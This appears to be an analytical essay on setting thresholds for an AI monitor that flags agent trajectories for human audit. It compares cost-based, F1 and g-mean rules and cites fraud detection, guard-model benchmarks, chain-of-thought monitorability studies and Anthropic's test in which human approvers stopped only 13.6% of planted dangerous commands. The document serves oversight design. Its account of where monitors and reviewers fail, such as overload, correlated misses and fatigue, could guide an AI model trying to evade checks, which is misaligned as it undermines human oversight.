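Precision at k cannot reach 100% when there are fewer frauds than alerts. On the first day of the test there were 55 frauds, so even a perfect system would have had a precision of only 55% on its 100 alerts. The invented company's maximum is 5%, because it has 10 harms and 200 audits. Its precision of 2.7% is 54% of that maximum, the same percentage as its recall, although 2.7% looks very low by itself.

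Precision varies a lot with the base rate. *PixSim*, by Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation of Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, in which about 0.006% of payments were fraudulent and 6% of alerts were correct. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft system for detecting cyberattacks and judged 80% of them correct. That system looks for further signs of attack in incidents already under investigation, where real attacks are presumably much more common than in ordinary traffic. Neither figure is a good forecast for an AI monitor, whose base rate may differ from both.

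The fraud research also shows that a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee precise top alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested classifiers on more than 75 million real card transactions, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A classifier trained only on cases investigators had recently checked had by far the worst AUROC, which measures overall ranking. Yet its top alerts were more precise than those of two classifiers with more training data. It had learned to tell frauds from other suspicious transactions, the distinction that matters near the top of the list, but it ranked the millions of ordinary transactions poorly.

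Gulati and Wunder found the same problem in detecting language models' errors. In one of their tests, the probe and the model's own judgement did not differ clearly in AUROC, but with 5% of cases reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

### A fixed threshold or a daily list

The company could wait until the end of the day and audit the 200 highest scores, or it could set a threshold of 2.89 in advance and audit each flag as it arrives.

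The daily list always selects the 200 highest-scoring items for audit, while a fixed threshold gives 200 flags only on average. If flags arrive independently, the number will be between about 172 and 228 on 95% of days. Reviewers will have spare time on quiet days and won't be able to finish on busy ones. If they drop the flags they can't read, they lose about 3% of all flags, and recall falls from 54% to 53%.

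*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on real online purchases, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. It proved that the best fixed threshold is the one where the share of scores above it equals the share of transactions investigators can inspect, which is how the company got 2.89. When investigators could inspect up to 20% of transactions, the share of frauds they caught with that threshold was at most about five percentage points lower than with a list at the end of the day.

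They also tested a threshold that changes during the day, depending on how many inspections are left and how many more transactions are likely to arrive. If investigators use up their inspections quickly, the threshold rises to save the rest for very suspicious cases. If the day is nearly over and many inspections are left, it falls. The changing threshold came within one percentage point of the list.

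Setting the threshold too low does much more damage than either of these differences. Reviewers who take flags in order of arrival use up their audits early, often on weak cases, and have none left for a very high-scoring case that arrives in the afternoon.

The list has slightly higher recall but delays audits by up to a day. If an immediate audit prevents all of the damage and an audit the next morning prevents only 30%, the fixed threshold averts about $530,000 a day and the list about $163,000. A list makes sense when the audit's purpose is to learn from what happened, or when the damage is easy to undo. For leaks and other irreversible harms, the company needs a real-time threshold. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model alerts as a daily list for simplicity, but note that real card systems raise them as transactions come in.

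### Bursts and queues

Reviewers could leave the flags they don't get to for the next day instead of dropping them. But if the threshold produces 200 flags a day on average and reviewers can do exactly 200 audits a day, the backlog will keep growing, because reviewers can't save unused audits from a quiet day for a busy one. After 100 days the average backlog would be about 110 flags, or about half a day's work.

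Raising the threshold to 2.95 would fix this. The monitor would produce about 164 flags a day, leaving reviewers almost a fifth of their time to catch up. The company would miss only about one more harm every four days.

Real flags also come in bursts. Suppose a broken tool makes many agents behave oddly and adds 500 harmless flags to the usual 200. If reviewers audit a random 200 of the 700, they will find about 1.6 harms that day instead of 5.4. They will do better if they audit the highest-scoring flag in the queue instead of the oldest, unless the broken tool also produces very high scores. Grouping the 500 would help even more, since one audit may explain them all. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues do something similar by counting cards instead of transactions, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all the recent payments on that card.

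The Pix simulation shows how badly a fixed threshold can fail when reviewers have a deadline. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with one that rises as the queue gets longer. These are the shares of alerts that expired before anyone had dealt with them:

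| Staffing | Fixed threshold | Threshold that rises with the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, with shifts that match demand | 2% | 1% |
| Same hours, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 3% |
| Three analysts, with shifts that match demand | 77% | 12% |

Matching analysts' shifts to demand reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2% without extra hours or a better model. An AI company could get a similar benefit with little effort by finding out when its agents produce the most flags and scheduling auditors for those times. The exact percentages depend on the team's assumptions, including a typical review time of six minutes, and on analysts taking alerts in the order they arrive.

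The rising threshold failed when the team made the fraud scores much noisier. So many payments then scored near the maximum that the threshold could not rise far enough to exclude most of them, and 99% of alerts expired. A threshold that responds to the queue therefore needs scores that still distinguish between cases near the maximum.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Some designs send people the cases that the model is least sure about instead of the most suspicious ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, January 2026) proposes two thresholds. The system automatically rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts cases above the upper one, and a person reviews everything in between. Muric and Minton show that when the number of reviews is fixed, people should review the cases whose probability is closest to 50%.

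Their reasoning is that without a review, the system picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability

min(p, 1 − p)

A perfect reviewer removes the risk of a wrong decision, so a review is most valuable when p, the estimated probability of harm, is 50%. When p is 95%, the system already treats the case as harmful, and a review has only a 5% chance of changing the outcome.

This argument depends on two assumptions that don't hold for the invented company. The first is that the system makes an automatic decision on both sides of the threshold. The company's monitor only puts trajectories in a queue, so if nobody audits a trajectory with a 95% chance of being harmful, nothing stops the harm. If the company has one audit left and must choose between that trajectory and one with a 40% chance, it should audit the first, which averts $95,000 on average instead of $40,000. Under Muric and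 Minton's rule, it would audit the one at 40%.

The second assumption is that both kinds of error are equally bad. Muric and Minton leave unequal costs outside their paper, although they say the framework could include them. Suppose the company's monitor could block trajectories automatically, and each wrongly blocked one cost $1,000. The value of a review would then be the smaller of

p × $100,000 and (1 − p) × $1,000

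An audit is most useful when p, the probability that a trajectory is harmful, is about 1%. Blocking a harmless trajectory does much less damage than missing a harmful one, so the system should block a trajectory at 50% without waiting for a person. With 200 audits a day, the company would automatically block every trajectory above about 36%, which is one or two a day, and reviewers would read the 200 or so with the next-highest probabilities.

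The company would audit almost the same trajectories under either approach. Harm is so rare that fewer than one trajectory a day has a probability of harm above 50%, so the 200 closest to 50% are nearly always the 200 most suspicious. The choice matters more for a monitor that often assigns high probabilities, or during an attack that produces many obvious cases.

Automatic decisions can save reviewers a lot of time if the scores are good. In the Pix simulation with six analysts, criminals kept 12% of the money at stake under a fixed threshold that also blocked the highest-scoring payments outright, compared with 22% under the rising threshold, which blocked nothing without a review. With three analysts, the two did about equally well. But with the noisiest scores the team tested, the blocking rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days, and the total cost was nearly eight times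 the value of the fraud it was meant to stop.

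## Setting the threshold by F1

The F1 rule picks the threshold that maximizes F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. It needs only labelled examples, so the company doesn't have to supply a cost, a cap or a number of audits. But any threshold trades misses against false alarms, and under this rule the trade-off depends on the monitor's accuracy and the base rate rather than on a decision by the company.

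F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. At the threshold of 2.33, the invented company has a recall of 75% and a precision of 0.7%. Their ordinary average is 38%, but F1 is only 1.5%. In counts, the same formula is

F1 = 2 × true flags ÷ (harmful items + all flags)

True negatives, the harmless items that the monitor leaves alone, don't appear in it.

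### Half of the best F1

Suppose F1 currently equals F, and the company considers flagging one more trajectory, which has a probability p of being harmful. On average this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises if 2p ÷ 1 is greater than F, so the extra flag is worth raising when

p > F ÷ 2

Removing a flag works the same way in reverse. At the best threshold, neither adding nor removing a flag raises F1, so the rule flags everything whose probability of harm exceeds half of the best achievable F1.

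Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this by cutting the range of scores into narrow bands and comparing F1 with and without each band. They also gave a version for scores that aren't probabilities. The monitor should flag a score when the odds of harm, calculated from the likelihood ratio and the base rate, are at least

true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags + misses)

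where the counts are those at the best threshold.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off probability can't exceed 50%. Its exact value depends on the other items in the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if that is the highest chance in its batch. If all the other items in a large batch have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the same item is not flagged.

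Under the F1 rule, improving the monitor can raise the cut-off. If harmful scores averaged 4 instead of 3, the best F1 would rise from 0.22 to 0.55, and the cut-off from 11% to 28%. The company would then stop auditing trajectories with a 20% chance of harm, although missing a harmful one would do as much damage as before. Under the expected-cost rule, the cut-off would stay at 1 in 2,000.

Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every item the same score, the best F1 comes from flagging everything. Something similar happened when they assigned 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles and chose a threshold for each label to maximise the average F1 across labels. The classifier could barely predict some rare labels, and it attached several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A company that tuned a separate F1 threshold for each type of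 harm could get a very large number of flags for the types its monitor can't detect.

### The company's two F1 thresholds

At the real base rate of 1 in 10,000, the company gets its best F1, 0.22, at a threshold of 3.88. The monitor then raises 7 flags a day. About 2 of them are real, and its recall is 19%. The other 193 daily audits go unused. Using them on the next-highest scores would cost about $9,700 a day and find 3.5 more harms, which would otherwise cost $350,000.

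The cut-off of 11% is right only if a miss is about 8 times as bad as a needless audit, which corresponds to a loss of about $450 per miss, but the company estimates that a miss is 1,999 times as bad.

Now suppose the company tunes the threshold on a test set in which half of the trajectories are harmful. The highest F1 on that set is 0.93, at a threshold of 1.46. On the company's real traffic, that threshold produces about 7,300 flags a day, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 0.13%. This threshold would be right if a miss were about 11,000 times as bad as a needless audit. Reviewers who audited 200 of those flags a day, chosen at random, would find about one harm every four days.

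The monitor and the metric are the same in both cases, but changing the share of harmful items in the data changes the number of flags by a factor of 1,000. By luck, the threshold from the balanced test set suits the company's costs much better. With enough reviewers, it would cost about $425,000 a day in audits and misses, compared with $809,000 for the threshold tuned at the real base rate. For a company whose misses cost $450 each, the threshold tuned at the real base rate would cost less.

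Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, worked out how the F1 rule behaves as positives become rarer. For two bell curves as far apart as the company's, their likelihood-ratio cut-offs give these results:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio at the best F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.3 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 258 | 36% |
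| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,200 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20,000 | 4% |

They regard this as a defect because a classifier tuned this way ends up ignoring the rare class. The expected-cost rule also raises its threshold when harm becomes rarer, so falling recall isn't a defect in itself. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the company's costs would still justify a recall of 28%, seven times what the F1 rule gives.

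The F1 threshold is also hard to estimate when harm is rare. A day's data has only about two true flags above 3.88. If one more harmful trajectory scored above that, F1 for the day would jump from about 0.24 to 0.33. The threshold with the highest F1 on a sample may therefore be highest by chance, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. This is most likely to happen with very high thresholds because their F1 depends on so few items. In their simulations with an uninformative classifier and a million examples, the tuned threshold flagged almost nothing when positives were rare, even though flagging everything was the best choice in theory.

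### F-beta

The usual response to unequal costs is F-beta, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight when β is greater than 1:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true flags ÷ (β² × harmful items + all flags)

The argument for F1 carries over. One more flag adds (1 + β²)p to the top and 1 to the bottom, so the cut-off probability is

F* ÷ (1 + β²)

where F* is the best achievable F-beta. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, proved this for any positive β, using a definition of F-beta that leaves out the factor 1 + β². In terms of costs, the rule treats a miss as

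(1 + β²) ÷ F* − 1

times as bad as a false alarm. That equals β² only when F* is 1, which requires a perfect monitor. For F1, the ratio is 1 to 1 only if the monitor makes no mistakes, and it rises as the monitor gets worse.

These are the results for the company at the real base rate:

| β | Threshold | Recall | Flags a day | Needless audits that one miss counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 19% | 7 | 8 |
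| 2 | 3.57 | 29% | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 35% | 40 | 36 |
| 8.1 | 2.89 | 54% | 200 | 156 |
| 38 | 2.04 | 83% | 2,090 | 1,999 |

Even β = 3, which seems to favor recall strongly, leaves 160 of the 200 audits unused. The company would need a β of 38 to reproduce the expected-cost threshold. Using the obvious guess, the square root of 1,999 (about 45), would lower the threshold to 1.94 and treat a miss as equivalent to about 2,640 needless audits.

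So β can stand in for stated costs if someone chooses it for a particular monitor at a particular base rate, which could be useful when a software tool can only optimise F-beta. The ratio implied by a large β also changes fairly little when conditions change. If harm became ten times as common, a β of 38 would make a miss equivalent to about 1,620 needless audits, close to 1,999, whereas with F1 the ratio would halve, from 8 to 4. But finding the right β requires the costs, the base rate and the ROC curve, and a company that has all three can calculate the lowest-cost threshold directly.

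*RealVuln*, a benchmark of tools that search software for security flaws, shows that the choice of β can change which tool ranks first. Pellew and Raza (2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects and ranked them by F-beta with β = 3, because a missed flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Their own company's scanner, Kolega.Dev, came first with 73.0 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7. Under F1, Sonnet scored higher, with 60.9 to Kolega.Dev's 52.4. Pellew and Raza disclose the conflict of interest and publish their data, so anyone can recompute the ranking.

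They describe F1 as assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and β = 3 as weighting recall nine times as heavily as precision. By the formula above, neither description gives the actual number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Kolega.Dev scores 73.0, and at that score finding one more flaw raises its result as much as avoiding about 13 false alarms. For Sonnet the figure is 18.

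A direct comparison doesn't require choosing β. The published scores imply that Kolega.Dev found about 81% of the flaws with a precision of 39%, and that Sonnet found about 50% with a precision of 78%. Kolega.Dev therefore raised roughly four extra false alarms for each extra flaw it found. Sonnet is the better choice unless the user would accept that many false alarms to find one more flaw.

An earlier paper on matching database records gives the general objection. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall. The weight on recall is

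harmful items ÷ (harmful items + all flags)

F1 puts less weight on recall and more on precision when a monitor raises more flags. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, never on the method being evaluated. Powers (2015) goes further in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calling the measure unsuitable for most purposes.

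### Guard models and monitors scored by F1

F1 is still common in research on guard models. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for Chinese text, uses it as the core metric because accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. This is a fair objection to accuracy, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the company's traffic but have an F1 of 0.

*TRACE* (2026) uses F1 to score guards on prompts, reasoning and replies, and also reports their false positive and miss rates. Among papers on AI agents, *DreamGuard* (2026) calculates F1 over whole trajectories, counting a trajectory as flagged if any of its steps is flagged. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), also on agents, reports F1 alongside accuracy, precision and recall.

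Most of these papers use F1 to compare systems, not to recommend a threshold for deployment, but the two uses can get mixed up. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates its average scores using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. This amounts to using F1 to choose between two thresholds after seeing the correct labels, which is impossible with live traffic.

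*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) instead fixes the threshold at a probability of 0.5 and reports F1 at that threshold, along with a measure that covers all thresholds. Using a fixed threshold is closer to how people use a guard, but 0.5 maximises F1 only for a classifier that makes no errors.

Other researchers avoid F1, as Pramod and colleagues do, or report other measures alongside it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate separately. *ExpGuard* (2026), which studies guards for finance, healthcare and law, calls F1 a robust summary but adds five more measures, including both error rates, because misses and false alarms have such different consequences in those fields.

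The clearest evidence against F1 as a headline score comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. About 53% of its 571 records are. If the share of unsafe records is π, a model that answers "unsafe" every time has an F1 of

2π ÷ (1 + π)

which is 0.690 here. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed many of the unsafe ones.

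Wang and colleagues conclude that F1 alone can't measure how well a model separates the two classes. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, is 0.5 for a model that flags everything, the same as for guessing. The high F1 for flagging everything is more reasonable as a guide to action, however. Compared with flagging all of those records, o3-mini would avoid about 260 false alarms but miss about 135 unsafe records, so flagging everything is better if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. This wouldn't hold for real traffic, where unsafe records are far rarer.

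### The geometric mean

Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI also turned away from F1 in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They wanted to measure how easily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They prefer the geometric mean of recall and the true negative rate, or g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − FPR))

The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains the choice with five imaginary models. A monitor catches 99% of each model's misbehaviour and clears 99% of its good behaviour, so all five are equally easy to monitor. But one model misbehaves 90% of the time and another 1%. F1 is 0.99 for the first and 0.66 for the second (the post gives 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66). By F1, the model that misbehaves least would look the hardest to monitor. The g-mean is 0.99 for both, because recall and the true negative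 rate are each calculated within one class.

Later work on chain-of-thought monitoring uses the square of this measure, which is the product of recall and the true negative rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the product itself. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a version of this product for experiments in which researchers add a cue to a question and a monitor judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

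In those experiments nobody knows which individual answers the cue caused. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 20% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 cued answers given when it is present, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of those cued answers, the measure uses 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, as its recall. The measure then multiplies this recall by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one with the cue and one without, so that good results on the easy negatives don't hide poor results on the hard ones.

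Choosing the threshold by g-mean solves only one of F1's problems. On the company's curves, the g-mean is highest at a threshold of 1.5, where the likelihood ratio is 1. This threshold would be the same for a balanced test set and for real traffic, so the company could tune it on either. But at 1.5 the monitor raises about 6,700 flags a day, more than 33 times as many as reviewers can audit.

Holzmann and Klar consider this independence from the base rate undesirable in a threshold. As with a fixed cap on false positives, the implied weight of a miss relative to a needless audit then changes with the base rate. One miss counts the same as 9,999 needless audits when 1 in 10,000 trajectories is harmful, but the same as only 9 when 1 in 10 is.

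The g-mean can also hide which kind of error a monitor makes. The blog post compares two monitors with a g-mean of 0.8. One has a recall of 64% and never raises a false alarm, and the other has a recall and true negative rate of 80%. Each day on the company's traffic, the first would miss 3.6 harms and waste no audits, while the second would miss 2 harms and raise 20,000 false flags.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) measured how often a monitor noticed when models were nudged toward certain answers, either openly or by implication. In one setting, making the nudge explicit raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points but left the squared g-mean almost unchanged (0.496 compared with 0.486), because the monitor also raised more false alarms. The higher detection rate would still matter to someone who cared mostly about misses.

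### Comparisons that suit F1

F1 works best when every system is tested on the same items, both kinds of error matter, and the number of true negatives is not very informative. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, give document search as an example, since even a poor search engine leaves out millions of irrelevant pages. They also suggest a more intuitive version, F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which is the share of correct flags among all items that are harmful, flagged or both. It ranks systems in the same order as F1. At the company's best F1, this share is 12%, or about 2 out of 15.

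*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a task of this kind, in which a monitor reads the record of an AI agent doing research and lists the commands in which the agent cheated. Most commands involve no cheating. If an agent listed its files a hundred more times, that would add a hundred easy true negatives without making the monitor any better, and F1 does not count them. The score is the F1 for each record, averaged over 169 records, and nobody has to convert it into a number of audits. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100, which shows that locating the cheating is still hard.

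F1 compares monitors most fairly when they all raise the same number of flags, because the weights that Hand and Christen object to are then the same for every monitor. If each monitor sends the company its 200 highest-scoring trajectories, F1 is 2 × true flags ÷ 210 for all of them. The monitor with the highest F1 is then the one that finds the most harm, which the audit-budget rule would also favour.

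Ignoring true negatives doesn't require F1 either. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe a measure for card fraud that leaves them out but keeps the costs fixed:

cost of an investigation × (k × misses + all flags)

Here k is the cost of a missed fraud divided by the cost of an investigation. If an investigation costs $50 and k is 2,000, this equals the company's daily cost of audits and misses, which is lowest at the expected-cost threshold of 2.04.

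## Allowing for reviewers who make mistakes

The four rules assume that a harm is prevented once someone audits it. Real reviewers miss some harms, and they probably miss more when they are rushed. The company should therefore care about the share of harms that the monitor flags and a reviewer then recognises:

share of harms caught = monitor's recall × reviewers' detection rate

The detection rate is the share of flagged harmful trajectories that reviewers recognise as harmful.

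### More flags, less time for each

Suppose the invented company sets the threshold at 2.89, which produces 200 flags a day, and its reviewers spend half an hour on each flag and recognise 90% of the harms among them. The monitor flags 54% of harms, so the company catches 49%. Now suppose the company lowers the threshold to 2.33 and asks the same people to read all 1,007 flags. They have six minutes for each and recognise only 60% of the harms among them. The monitor flags 75% of harms, but the company catches 45%. The lower threshold would catch more only if reviewers still recognised more than about 65% of the flagged harms.

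A detection rate that is the same at every workload hardly affects the threshold. Under the audit-budget rule it has no effect, because it reduces the value of every audit by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. Under the expected-cost rule, an audit is worth doing when

p > c ÷ (r × L)

where r is the detection rate. If the company had unlimited reviewers who always recognised 60% of harms, its threshold would rise only from 2.04 to 2.21.

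The threshold moves much more when the detection rate falls with the workload. Suppose it falls in a straight line through the two invented figures, losing 3.7 percentage points for every 100 extra flags:

| Flags a day | Threshold | Minutes per flag | Monitor's recall | Detection rate | Harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.10 | 60 | 46% | 94% | 43% |
| 200 | 2.89 | 30 | 54% | 90% | 49% |
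| 440 | 2.62 | 14 | 65% | 81% | 52% |
| 1,007 | 2.33 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 2,090 | 2.04 | 3 | 83% | 20% | 16% |

The company would do best with about 440 flags a day. Each extra flag leaves reviewers less time for all the others, and the price of an audit doesn't include the harm this causes. At 200 flags a day, one more flag would avert $573 of harm on average, but reviewers would have less time for the rest of the queue and would let through about $202 of harm there. The two amounts are equal at about 440 flags.

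This result assumes that reviewers' accuracy falls in a straight line as their workload grows. If accuracy instead fell by the same number of points with each doubling of the workload, the best number of flags would be about 275, and the company would catch hardly any more harm than with 200. The company can't find the best threshold by measuring its reviewers' accuracy at only two workloads, because two measurements would fit either pattern.

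Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly judged 10% of harmless flags to be harmful, 200 audits a day would produce about 19 false reports and 5 true ones. Someone would have to check those reports too.

### A detector paired with a busy person

The psychologists Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled this arrangement in *Systems with Human Monitors*, using an automatic alarm and the person who responds to it, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. They treated the two as noisy detectors of the same events, with partly correlated errors. Designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload.

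The correlation between the reviewers' mistakes and the monitor's matters because the reviewers' detection rate has to be their rate for flagged harms, which may differ from their rate for all harms. Suppose reviewers would recognise 70% of the company's harms if they read every trajectory, and the monitor flags 54%. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the monitor's, the reviewers and monitor together catch 38% of harms. If reviewers recognise every harm that the monitor flags, the figure is 54%. If they are best at recognising the harms that the monitor misses, it could be as low as 24%. The company therefore has to measure its reviewers on flagged trajectories.

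People also tend to underuse alarms. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence that operators become more willing to report a problem after an alarm, but by less than they should. A flag at the 2.89 threshold multiplies the odds that a trajectory is harmful by about 280, so a reviewer who demands as much proof for a flagged trajectory as for a randomly chosen one will dismiss some real harms.

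### When most alarms are false

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this in four experiments with 256 participants. They ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned them of faulty containers while they worked on other tasks. The alarm always caught 80% of faults and had a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied how common faults were, which moved the alarm's precision between 10% and 90%.

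In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. At 10% precision, they eventually responded to only about 16% of alarms. In the groups with precision of 50% or less, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of alarms. Ignoring alarms was often sensible, because the experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally. An operator should respond more often if misses do far more harm than false alarms.

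In the second experiment, participants could take about eight seconds to check the container, and the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even at 10% precision, people checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. In the fourth, participants had an additional task, and those with 10% precision again ignored most alarms.

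These results are fairly encouraging for the company, since an audit is a way of checking an alarm. They also suggest that workload matters more than false alarms alone. But a check in the experiment took seconds and always gave the right answer, while an audit takes half an hour and may be inconclusive. The company's precision is also lower than any in the experiments, at 2.7% with 200 flags and 0.7% with 1,007.

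Results can even improve when false alarms increase. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In the second, they lowered the alert threshold, which changed the alert's errors per 80 aircraft from 10 false alarms and 10 misses to 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

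The pilots' overall response time did not change significantly, although in some conditions they were about a second slower. They were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless passes, with a sensitivity (the distance between the two bell curves, in standard deviations) of 3.38 instead of 1.89. They also kept the cursor closer to its target, probably because they could rely on the alert to warn them and watch the traffic display less.

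Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in sensitivity, and the two experiments used different pilots. About 70% of alerts were still real after the change, and Wickens and Colcombe warned that the cry-wolf effect could be much worse where real events are extremely rare, as they are for the company.

### When most flags are harmless

A reviewer who reads every flag carefully may still miss harms because harms are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of bags that contained a target. When they cut the share from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Later studies also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

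For the company's reviewers, the share of targets is the monitor's precision. At 200 flags a day, about one in 37 is a real harm. At 1,007 flags a day, it is about one in 134, not far from the three or four cancers per 1,000 women that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives for breast screening in North America. Lowering the threshold therefore makes reviewers less accurate, both because they have less time for each flag and because a smaller share of the flags are real harms.

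*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, attributes the effect mainly to a change in people's own thresholds. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from harmless items about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. That is a poor policy when a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

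The effect doesn't appear in every study. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards, identifying cancerous blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces in which it appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, people sometimes did the opposite and counted more items as targets when targets became rare. In a mammography task, researchers reversed the effect by giving participants exaggerated feedback about their misses.

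Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Their 60 participants searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. If this explanation is right, shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

The effect is hard to remove, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as "particularly stubborn". Wolfe's team tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting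 known targets did no better than having a second person screen every case.

The company could still add known harmful trajectories to the queue, if only to measure the reviewers' detection rate. Replacing the ten weakest of its 200 daily flags with planted ones would let through about $5,900 of harm a day. The swap would pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by a little over one percentage point. The research on feedback suggests that reviewers should practice in concentrated sessions, because telling them the answer after every routine audit would mostly teach them that flags are harmless.

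### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The most direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

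The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. From these figures one can work out how the two would do together:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

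The classifier caught 89% of the commands (the monitor's recall), and testers stopped about 15% of those (the detection rate). Testers stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so their mistakes were correlated. If either one could block a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the classifier could only refer commands to the testers, as in the company's arrangement, the pair would have stopped 13%.

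Trained auditors would surely do better than these testers, who approved actions while doing other work, with none of their own code at risk and no warning that a particular command was suspicious. Auditors know that each action they review was flagged as suspicious, and they have time set aside to review it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start.

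Anthropic was also testing its own product, with commands chosen for the study. It reports no false positive rate for the classifier on the testers' ordinary commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to fully explain, but the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

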